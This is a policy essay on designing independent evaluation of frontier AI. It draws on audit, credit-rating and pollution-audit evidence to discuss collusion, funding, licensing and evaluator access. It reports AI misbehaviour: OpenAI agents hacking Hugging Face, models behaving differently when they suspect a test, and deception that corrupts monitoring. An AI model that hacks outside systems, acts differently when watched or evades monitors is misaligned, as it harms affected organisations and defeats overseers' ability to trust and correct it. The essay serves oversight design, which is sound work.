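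The board's design gives it some protection from the accounting industry's influence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints its five members and approves its budget. Only two of the five may be certified public accountants. The board's money comes mostly from compulsory fees on public companies and brokers, so it does not need the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

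Inspectors choose some finished audits and examine the firm's working papers. The most serious findings concern audits in which they believe the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence. The share of inspected audits in which the PCAOB's staff reported such deficiencies rose each year from 29 percent in 2020 to 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024. The four largest firms had lower rates, at 26 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024.

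These figures show that qualified, registered firms often fall short of professional standards, and that outsiders would rarely know this without access to the working papers. They do not show that two in five American audits are bad, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky and usually examine only parts of each one. A deficiency means that the auditor did too little to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct. The rise up to 2023 could reflect worse audits, tougher inspectors or a different selection of companies.

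Better evidence on whether inspection improves audits comes from foreign companies with shares listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them with auditors in countries that refused. Auditors whom the board could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment, but its results are more encouraging than the evidence on personal signatures.

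Inspectors can also lose their independence. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed the working papers for some of those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An AI oversight board should keep secret which evaluations it will inspect until the evaluator has handed over its files, and should restrict staff moves between the board and the firms it inspects.

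Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to keep the materials behind each report for at least five years and give the regulator access on request. Congress's audit office would also report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed IVOs. But section 5 of the bill lacks a duty that a designer should add, which is for the regulator to inspect finished assessments routinely, as the PCAOB does with audits.

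The small size of the market would make inspection easier. If all six companies in the White House accord came under the bill, its six-monthly reports would produce about 12 assessments a year. A modest team could inspect them all, which would avoid sampling bias. But with so few assessments, a change from three deficient ones to five could easily be chance, so the regulator should pay more attention to what went wrong in each than to the count.

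### The objection that private auditing outsources regulation

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for public comments on holding AI systems accountable. Labor and civil-society groups objected that private auditing would hand regulation to the industry. The AI Now Institute (2023) similarly argued in *Algorithmic Accountability* that audits could entrench the power of technology companies and distract from stronger measures. On this view, even honest auditors pose a danger, because they have to decide which harms to look for and how much risk is tolerable without a public vote.

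Some details of the US measures support the objection. Under both SB 813 and the July FRONTIER bill, applicants propose their own methods, so evaluators help write the standards they will apply. California's agency must also convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, but the law does not guarantee a place for the people whom AI systems affect.

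Supporters of private auditing answer that governments lack the staff and speed to do the work themselves. In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, King praises the bill for licensing IVOs instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Fathom, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 813, makes much the same argument and adds that competing organizations can improve their methods while the government keeps the power to revoke their licenses. A July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records related doubts about public expertise. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to set standards, but the final law does not include one. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI.

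This answer is only partly convincing, because supervising private evaluators also takes expertise. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026), a LessWrong post, criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office that would carry out those rules. A government that cannot hire people to test models may also struggle to hire people who can tell when an evaluator's tests are poor. Private auditing reduces the number of experts the state needs, but the state still needs some who are as skilled as the evaluators they supervise.

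When lawmakers reject private audits, public ones do not automatically replace them. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required annual independent audits, but lawmakers dropped the clause. Latham & Watkins note that the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. According to the committee, a version of California's 2025 law on advanced AI would also have required an annual audit, but the enacted law did not. In both states, developers ended up with less outside checking of any kind.

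The committee's account also suggests that not all of industry wants private auditors in charge. Business groups opposed a California bill on AI auditors, complaining that the field lacked adequate standards and a framework to hold auditors responsible for misconduct. Anthropic, however, wants mandatory independent evaluation and has asked governments to explore licensing evaluators. Both positions could serve developers' interests, because demanding perfect auditors can postpone audits indefinitely, and a licensing system that developers help design may suit them.

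The objection is strongest against schemes in which private evaluators decide what counts as safe. It is weaker if a public authority defines which replies are harmful and what rate of them is acceptable, and private firms only measure whether the model meets that standard. The authority could also require every evaluator to run a common set of tests before adding its own. Evaluators could still innovate, and the authority would notice if one of them regularly reported fewer harmful replies than others found in the same model.

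### Licensing bodies that compete by being lenient

Even a strict licensing body loses much of its influence if an evaluator it rejects can get an equally valid licence elsewhere. Licensing bodies may want applicants for the fees, the prestige or to attract an industry to their region. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main federal bills in December 2026 would override stronger state laws, so an evaluator might eventually deal with a federal regulator and several state authorities.

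American banking offers some evidence that overlapping authorities apply the same rules differently. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) could compare how they rated the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. The difference was due partly to state supervisors' attention to local economic conditions and partly to their resources. The study found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient in order to get jobs in the industry. A lenient AI regulator might likewise be short of staff or worried about local employers rather than corrupt.

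The EU's experience with medical devices is closer to AI licensing. National authorities designate private organizations, called notified bodies, to check higher-risk devices before sale. A manufacturer can apply to a notified body in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* sought approval for a fictional hip implant with the same kind of faults as a recalled product, and found notified bodies willing to help.

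The EU responded by having experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority when it assesses a notified body. New rules in 2017 kept these joint assessments and made the requirements stricter. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to move their older devices to the stricter system, partly because there were too few notified bodies to handle the work. AI regulators could face the same pressure to extend deadlines, since a developer with a legal duty to hire an evaluator will complain if no licensed one is available.

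A single national licensing body would prevent evaluators from shopping for a lenient one, but its mistakes would affect every evaluation. If there are several bodies, each should accept another's reports only after checking that they meet its own requirements. SB 813 does this by letting IVOs reuse documents from similar schemes if those documents satisfy California's rules. The bodies should also tell each other which evaluators they refuse or remove, and why, and be able to challenge each other's admissions. For example, if California removed evaluator A for failing to compare the two versions, the federal regulator would have to explain why A could keep its federal licence.

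## Choosing and paying evaluators without inviting collusion

Even if every evaluator had to meet strict licensing standards, the developer in the running case would still choose which one to hire. Suppose a regulator has licensed twelve evaluators. Eleven insist on comparing the test version of a model with the version customers use, and the twelfth usually doesn't. A developer with something to hide can hire the twelfth. Licensing more evaluators adds expertise, but it also gives the developer more chances to find a lax one, so reports can get worse as the number of evaluators grows.

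Economists have studied this problem most closely in credit rating. Companies that sell bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade how likely they are to repay, and investors use the grades for free. The agencies therefore depend on the companies they judge for income, as most paid AI evaluators do.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer that can withhold reports can shop for a good result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the model helps with 1 in 500 harmful requests, twice the rate the developer claims. Five evaluators send 600 requests each and report truthfully. Each has about a 30 percent chance of seeing no helpful replies. If the developer can publish one report and withhold the other four, it has an 83 percent chance of having at least one clean report to publish (1 − 0.7^5). If it must publish all five, the chance that every one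 is clean is about 0.2 percent.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this kind of market mathematically. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default. A rating agency studies the investment and receives a signal of its quality that is right more often than not. The agency shows its proposed rating to the issuer (the company selling the investment), which pays only if it wants the rating published. If an investment defaults after the agency rated it highly, the agency's reputation suffers. Some investors understand all this, but others take ratings at face value.

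A rating agency may propose a good rating after a bad signal, because issuers seldom pay to publish bad news. Even when agencies rate honestly, an issuer can choose to buy only the favorable ratings. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues show that a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one under a wide range of conditions. In a two-period version of their model, where an agency's reputation is worth the future business it brings, the market with one agency is more efficient in every case.

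Credit rating agencies in the economic model inflate ratings more when many investors take ratings at face value, when the agencies are less likely to be caught, and when the issuer is a large or repeat customer. The last condition is a particular concern for AI evaluators, since nearly all their potential clients are large and return with every new AI model.

Bolton and colleagues also examine a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the main rating agencies, under which issuers pay up front regardless of the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop around for a favorable one. To prevent that, agencies must also disclose every rating an issuer requests. Even then, an issuer can avoid agencies it expects to be strict. Up-front payment also gives agencies less reason to work carefully, since they get their fee regardless,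 so someone has to oversee their methods.

The AI equivalent of mandatory disclosure would be a register of evaluations. The developer would notify the regulator of each evaluation before it starts, and the evaluator would file its result even if the developer had ended the contract. Filings could stay confidential where the details are dangerous, but the regulator would still know if, for example, five evaluations had taken place and the developer had published only one.

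### Ratings after Fitch grew

The best-known evidence on competition between raters comes from the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to examine how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as Fitch's market share grew. The study covered 24 industries from 1995 to 2006 and controlled for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

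Those ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. When its share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine, with weaker statistical support. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

Ratings also tracked the market's pricing of bonds less closely and predicted defaults less well. In one test, where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade, the safer category. The ratio was only 2.2 where Fitch's share was high.

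Accounting data predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch expanded as elsewhere, and Fitch's growth did not follow growth in borrowing or profits. This makes it less likely that Fitch simply expanded in industries where defaults were hard to predict.

Becker and Milbourn think competition made reputation less valuable, because an agency that expects to lose part of its future business to a rival anyway has less reason to protect its good name. They reject ratings shopping as an explanation for their findings. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot suppress a grade it dislikes.

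Other researchers have questioned the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry effects. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found signs that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

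Competition sometimes improves evaluations. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered that market, and that competition improved the work of stock analysts. But analysts are paid indirectly by investors, and their short-term forecasts can soon be checked, whereas bond issuers often pay for their own ratings, and a bond may take 20 years to mature. Evaluations of catastrophic risk from AI are more like bond ratings, because the party being evaluated often pays and a wrong answer may go unnoticed for years. A designer therefore shouldn't expect competition alone to keep evaluators honest, though the ratings evidence is too mixed to show that competition must corrupt them.

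### When shading a report pays

An inequality helps to compare remedies. An evaluator that cares only about money will distort its report if *V* > *q* × *L*, where *V* is the value of the future business it would lose by reporting honestly, *q* is the chance that someone catches a false report, and *L* is the evaluator's loss if caught, including fines, other clients and perhaps its license.

Suppose evaluator A expects a false report to bring it $2 million of future work from the developer, and would lose $10 million if caught. The chance of detection must exceed 20 percent to deter A. If the regulator repeats one evaluation in ten, and each repeat exposes any false report, A's expected loss is only $1 million, so A still expects to profit from lying.

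The regulator can increase the penalty, but only up to a point. A small non-profit cannot pay a fine larger than its assets, and a regulator may hesitate to remove one of the few evaluators that understand biological weapons. If the most A can lose is $1 million, even certain detection will not deter it. Competition can also weaken deterrence. If rivals take so much of A's other business that its loss from exposure falls from $10 million to $4 million, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 20 to 50 percent. Becker and Milbourn suspect that competition has this effect in credit ratings.

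Random assignment lowers *V*, the other side of the inequality. If the regulator draws the next evaluator by lot, A's report doesn't affect whether A gets the job, so *V* falls toward zero. The developer could still offer a bribe, which would have to exceed $1 million if the chance of detection were 10 percent and the loss $10 million. But a bribe is a crime and can leave a trail, unlike quietly hiring a different evaluator the next year, which is legal.

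*V* is zero only if the evaluator wants nothing else from the developer, including consulting work, early access for research, or future jobs for its staff. The inequality treats shading as a calculated decision, but Brundage and colleagues also warn of unconscious bias toward the client. The chance of getting caught won't deter people who sincerely believe their own lenient judgments. Reducing *V* can still help with them because it removes part of the reason for the bias.

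### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct test of these ideas comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had respectable rules on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and recertification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not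 taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The other half carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
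- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit.
- Back-checks: engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

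To check the accuracy of audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the unchanged group. Auditors had reported 93 percent of those plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found 59 percent over it. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

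The reforms reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement can't be due simply to better auditors joining the new system. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors in the reformed group still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

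Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the unchanged group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

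The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This was probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

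### What the bundle of reforms hides

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80 percent reduction. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors might keep the higher pay without improving their audits. Back-checks are less effective if plants can still reward an auditor known for leniency, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover an honest audit.

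The evidence about individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the unchanged group, when accuracy pay began. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants in the unchanged group after a recent back-check at one of their clients, perhaps because they realized the colleges could check those plants too.

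The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits might fade if, for example, back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Random assignment with few developers and few evaluators

Gujarat's regulator could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. AI has far fewer evaluation organizations, and they are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred people working full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models. METR had perhaps 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had 15 to 20.

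A lottery protects less against collusion when few evaluators are qualified. If six developers need evaluations of biological risk every year and only three evaluators can do them, each evaluator will be assigned to each developer about once every three years, which is often enough for either side to remember a favor. If only one evaluator is qualified, the lottery has no effect. The regulator should run a separate lottery for each specialty, publish how many names went into it, and treat any draw from fewer than three as a reason to license or train more people.

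Yearly rotation may also waste too much time, since an evaluator might need months to learn a developer's systems before it can do useful work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need this kind of preparation. A two- or three-year term would suit AI evaluation better, provided that only the regulator can end it early. With a fixed term, the evaluator also has no reason to please the developer in the hope of renewal.

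Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to transfer from pollution audits to AI. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment. Two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a reply would help an attacker, and the developer may have changed the model between their tests. An evaluator paid a bonus for matching the back-check would also lose it for finding a real danger that the back-checker had missed.

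Planted faults are a better way to test evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could secretly arrange for an evaluator to receive a model with a known fault, such as a missing filter. An evaluator that missed the fault would lose its place in the next lottery. Because the regulator would already know about the fault, nobody would have to argue about whose judgment was better.

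Duflo and colleagues note that when a few evaluators dominate a market, they have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, even if the companies they examine hire them. But the paper adds that in very concentrated markets in the United States, reports have not been reliable without regulatory oversight.

### Payment designs for AI evaluation

Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators currently live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. They list several alternatives, including levies, insurers and funds run by a regulator, but recommend none of them because so little evidence exists. The main designs differ in who chooses the evaluator and in what the developer can still use as pressure:

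| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Pressure the developer can still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-rate fee | Developer | Developer | Hiring someone else next time |
| Free work with model credits | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Donors; the developer supplies credits | Withholding credits or future access |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers, by an agreed formula | Leaving the fund or influencing its board |
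| Compulsory levy | A regulator or independent body | Developers, by law | Lobbying over the levy and the body's budget |
| Insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Changing insurer or going without cover |

The criteria in California's SB 813, which CalMatters reproduces, let an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out an open reward for a clean report, much as up-front payment does in the model of credit ratings. But the developer can still choose a different IVO next year, and the law does not require publication of an assessment that the developer commissions and then withholds. Market rates may also be a poor guide, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the work.

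METR refuses payment for independent assessments, but it accepted about $400,000 in free OpenAI model credits for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerned OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The credits covered one cost of the experiments and left METR no profit, so they were a much smaller temptation than a fee.

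Even so, *V* was not zero. METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. Its investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that such considerations affected judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This unusually candid disclosure shows that an evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on the developer.

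Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a voluntary fund into which leading developers would each pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

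Six contributors would provide between $60 million and $300 million. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest public evaluators, has annual funding of £66 million, so even the lower figure would greatly enlarge the field. A single developer could no longer punish an evaluator by hiring its rival, but several could threaten to stop contributing if the fund kept choosing evaluators they disliked, so the fund's managers would have their own *V* to consider.

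AI companies cannot opt out of a compulsory levy. Public companies already fund the US audit regulator through one, and Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. However, a levy requires a law, and whoever controls the money could withhold it from evaluators for political reasons. To limit this risk, the law should fix the funding formula for several years and let the independent body keep unspent money.

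An insurer that must pay for an accident wants an accurate estimate of the risk, so Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for auditors. But an insurer cares about losses only up to its policy limit, which a catastrophe would far exceed. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be global and systemic, and that insurance would improve incentives only if robust liability laws made developers pay for harm. Some insurers have instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers might be well suited to funding evaluations of frequent, limited harms such as data leaks, while a levy paid for tests of catastrophic risk.

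Business customers could also pay, since they want to know whether a model is safe to use. Credit rating agencies once charged the users of their ratings. According to Becker and Milbourn, this depended on customers not passing the ratings on, and the switch to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. A report on an AI model would be even easier to copy.

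On balance, a levy combined with a lottery removes more of the developer's influence than any other design. Until a legislature creates such a system, a pooled fund that chooses the evaluators is better than a direct fee. If the developer must pay directly, the contract should at least fix the fee in advance, run for several years and require the evaluator to file its result with the regulator.

In the running case, the regulator would draw A by lot, and A would pay specialists B, C, D and E out of its fixed fee. But the specialists would then depend on A for future work, so the same problem could reappear between them and A. The regulator should set a minimum price for each 600-request share, and A should need the regulator's approval to replace a specialist who has filed a dissent.

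### Collusion among evaluators

Evaluators can also collude with each other without ever discussing a false report, if each avoids being the only one to deliver bad news. If evaluator C finds two helpful replies and hears that the other four evaluators found none, C may decide that its grading was too strict. To prevent this, each evaluator should file its results with the regulator before it sees anyone else's. The evaluators can compare results afterward, and the regulator can see who changed a grade and ask why.

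Having more evaluators makes a deliberate conspiracy harder, because a single honest one can expose the rest. If each of five evaluators had an independent 30 percent chance of refusing to join, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one refused. But evaluators that share a funder, a grading tool or a former employer may not decide independently, and the 83 percent figure would then be much too high.

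If two evaluators take turns back-checking each other, both benefit from being lenient. Gujarat avoided this problem because the colleges that did the back-checks never competed with the private auditors for the same plants. In AI, the back-checks could be done by a government institute, or by evaluators from another country that do not bid for the same work.

Some cooperation between evaluators protects the public. The AI Evaluator Forum's common standard, for instance, makes it harder for a developer to find an evaluator that will stay silent. But the forum's members should not agree on fees, divide developers among themselves or agree in advance on their reports' conclusions.

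### Antitrust and a jointly run fund

Developers that set up a fund together face antitrust risk because they are competitors. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output almost automatically, but they usually weigh the benefits and harms of other kinds of cooperation.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that month. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

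The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, which is different from paying jointly for tests. A fund that finds faults sooner might even help companies release products with more confidence. But a plaintiff could describe a badly designed fund in similar terms. If contributors agreed not to release a model until the fund's evaluator had approved it, a plaintiff could call that a limit on output. If they jointly set evaluators' fees, they could look like buyers fixing a price. A fund that learned every company's release dates could also pass them on to competitors.

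Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent non-profit partly to ease such concerns. It would help, but competitors can still make an illegal agreement through an intermediary, so the fund's rules matter as much as its legal form:

- Any developer may join on the same published terms.
- The non-profit sets fees and chooses evaluators without consulting contributors.
- Its staff keep each company's plans and unreleased results from the others.
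- Each developer decides alone whether to release its model, subject to any order from a regulator.

These rules also make evaluation more honest. Contributors cannot pick lenient evaluators because they have no say in who is chosen. Each developer makes its own release decision, so it cannot blame the fund for that decision.

A compulsory levy carries less antitrust risk, since companies that pay what a law demands have not made an agreement with each other. But it would not protect side deals. Engineers from rival companies in California's working groups can advise the state on how to test a model, but if they use the meetings to agree on when to release their own models, the state's invitation is unlikely to protect them.

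## Getting access that the developer does not control

Suppose a lottery selects evaluator A and a levy funds its fixed fee. The developer in the running case can no longer choose A or threaten its income, but it still decides what A sees. It can give A the test version with the extra filter, withhold its own staff's results, and black out parts of A's report before publication. An honest evaluator with poor access can still mislead people, because many readers will take "we found no problem" to mean that there is none.

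### What each kind of access lets an evaluator conclude

The public interface, which any customer can use, gives the least access. The evaluator sends requests and reads the replies. With enough requests, this can measure how often the model helps with harmful ones. The claimed rate of 1 in 1,000 took about 3,000 requests to test. A claim of 1 in a million would take about 3 million, or 300 days if the developer allowed only 10,000 a day. The evaluator also can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request, which matters if attackers can get around the filter.

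*Logits* are the scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text before it picks one. They show how close a model came to starting a different reply, so an evaluator doesn't have to repeat a request a thousand times to find that the model nearly helped. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces may reveal, for example, that a model refused because it suspected a test. They are an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, so a trace with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence of safety.

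A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. An evaluator with access to them can study what happens inside the model, or retrain it slightly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to see how bad things could get if the safeguards failed. In the running case, this test might show that the developer's claim depends entirely on the filter.

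Testing a model cannot reveal some facts, such as whether the company got worse results in its own tests. Evaluators can learn these only from internal records or staff. Useful records include test logs, incident reports, records of computing use and minutes of release decisions. Interviews help show whether staff follow the written procedures, but evaluators should check the answers against the records because managers may have coached the interviewees.

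Evaluators often call these degrees of access black-box, gray-box and white-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) define them in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defense and security think tank. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, gray-box access adds, for example, logits and limited retraining, and white-box access includes the weights and training data. They note that no common framework exists for describing an evaluator's access. The EU's code of practice, for instance, commits developers to give evaluators "sufficient access" without defining the term.

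### How access limits assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance combine access to the model with access to the company. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, rise steeply:

| Level | Typical access and duration | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of the model through an interface, logits, reasoning traces and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
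| 2: moderate | Some model internals, internal records and interviews with several teams, for months | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Weights, training data and authority to examine anything, for years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
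| 4: very high | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, several audit teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, A would mostly have to trust the developer's statement that customers use the version A tested. At level 2, auditors check this themselves, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two versions' replies. They also rerun a sample of the developer's tests. Comparing the versions through a customer account is simpler, but it doesn't work for a model that the developer uses only internally.

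In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. Access has since deepened, though the four developers involved could have refused it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them.

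When a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an *adverse inference*, which means counting the refusal against the company. Under a related rule, financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor should at least refuse to confirm a claim when the developer has withheld the evidence for it.

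### Six days at OpenAI

METR had deep access for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI set the terms. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August 2026. METR took no fee but accepted the free credits described earlier, and it published an unusually full account of the terms.

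OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It gave reasons for both dates, but the investigators had no mandate to check the reason for the first. OpenAI also agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added itself. The investigators could not assess earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's safeguards, or its plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page independent one. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account in advance, and confirming its claims was out of scope.

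Within these limits, the investigators had extensive access. They read unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute. But they could not send requests to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data, so they had to ask for what they wanted.

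That last limit nearly spoiled the investigation. The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, they randomly sampled the agents' messages and looked for the transcript that each one came from. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple, transparent search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact step that produced them.

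OpenAI had earlier chosen to go ahead with the incomplete data, on the understanding that the report would say so. The investigators' freedom to describe the gap probably gave the company a reason to fill it. Without that freedom, they would have had less bargaining power, and readers might have mistaken the first 285 or so transcripts for the whole record.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying but could not rule it out. A safer contract would let evaluators run a model from another source inside the developer's secure environment,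 at least to repeat a sample of the analysis. Using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would avoid sending one company's secrets to a competitor.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

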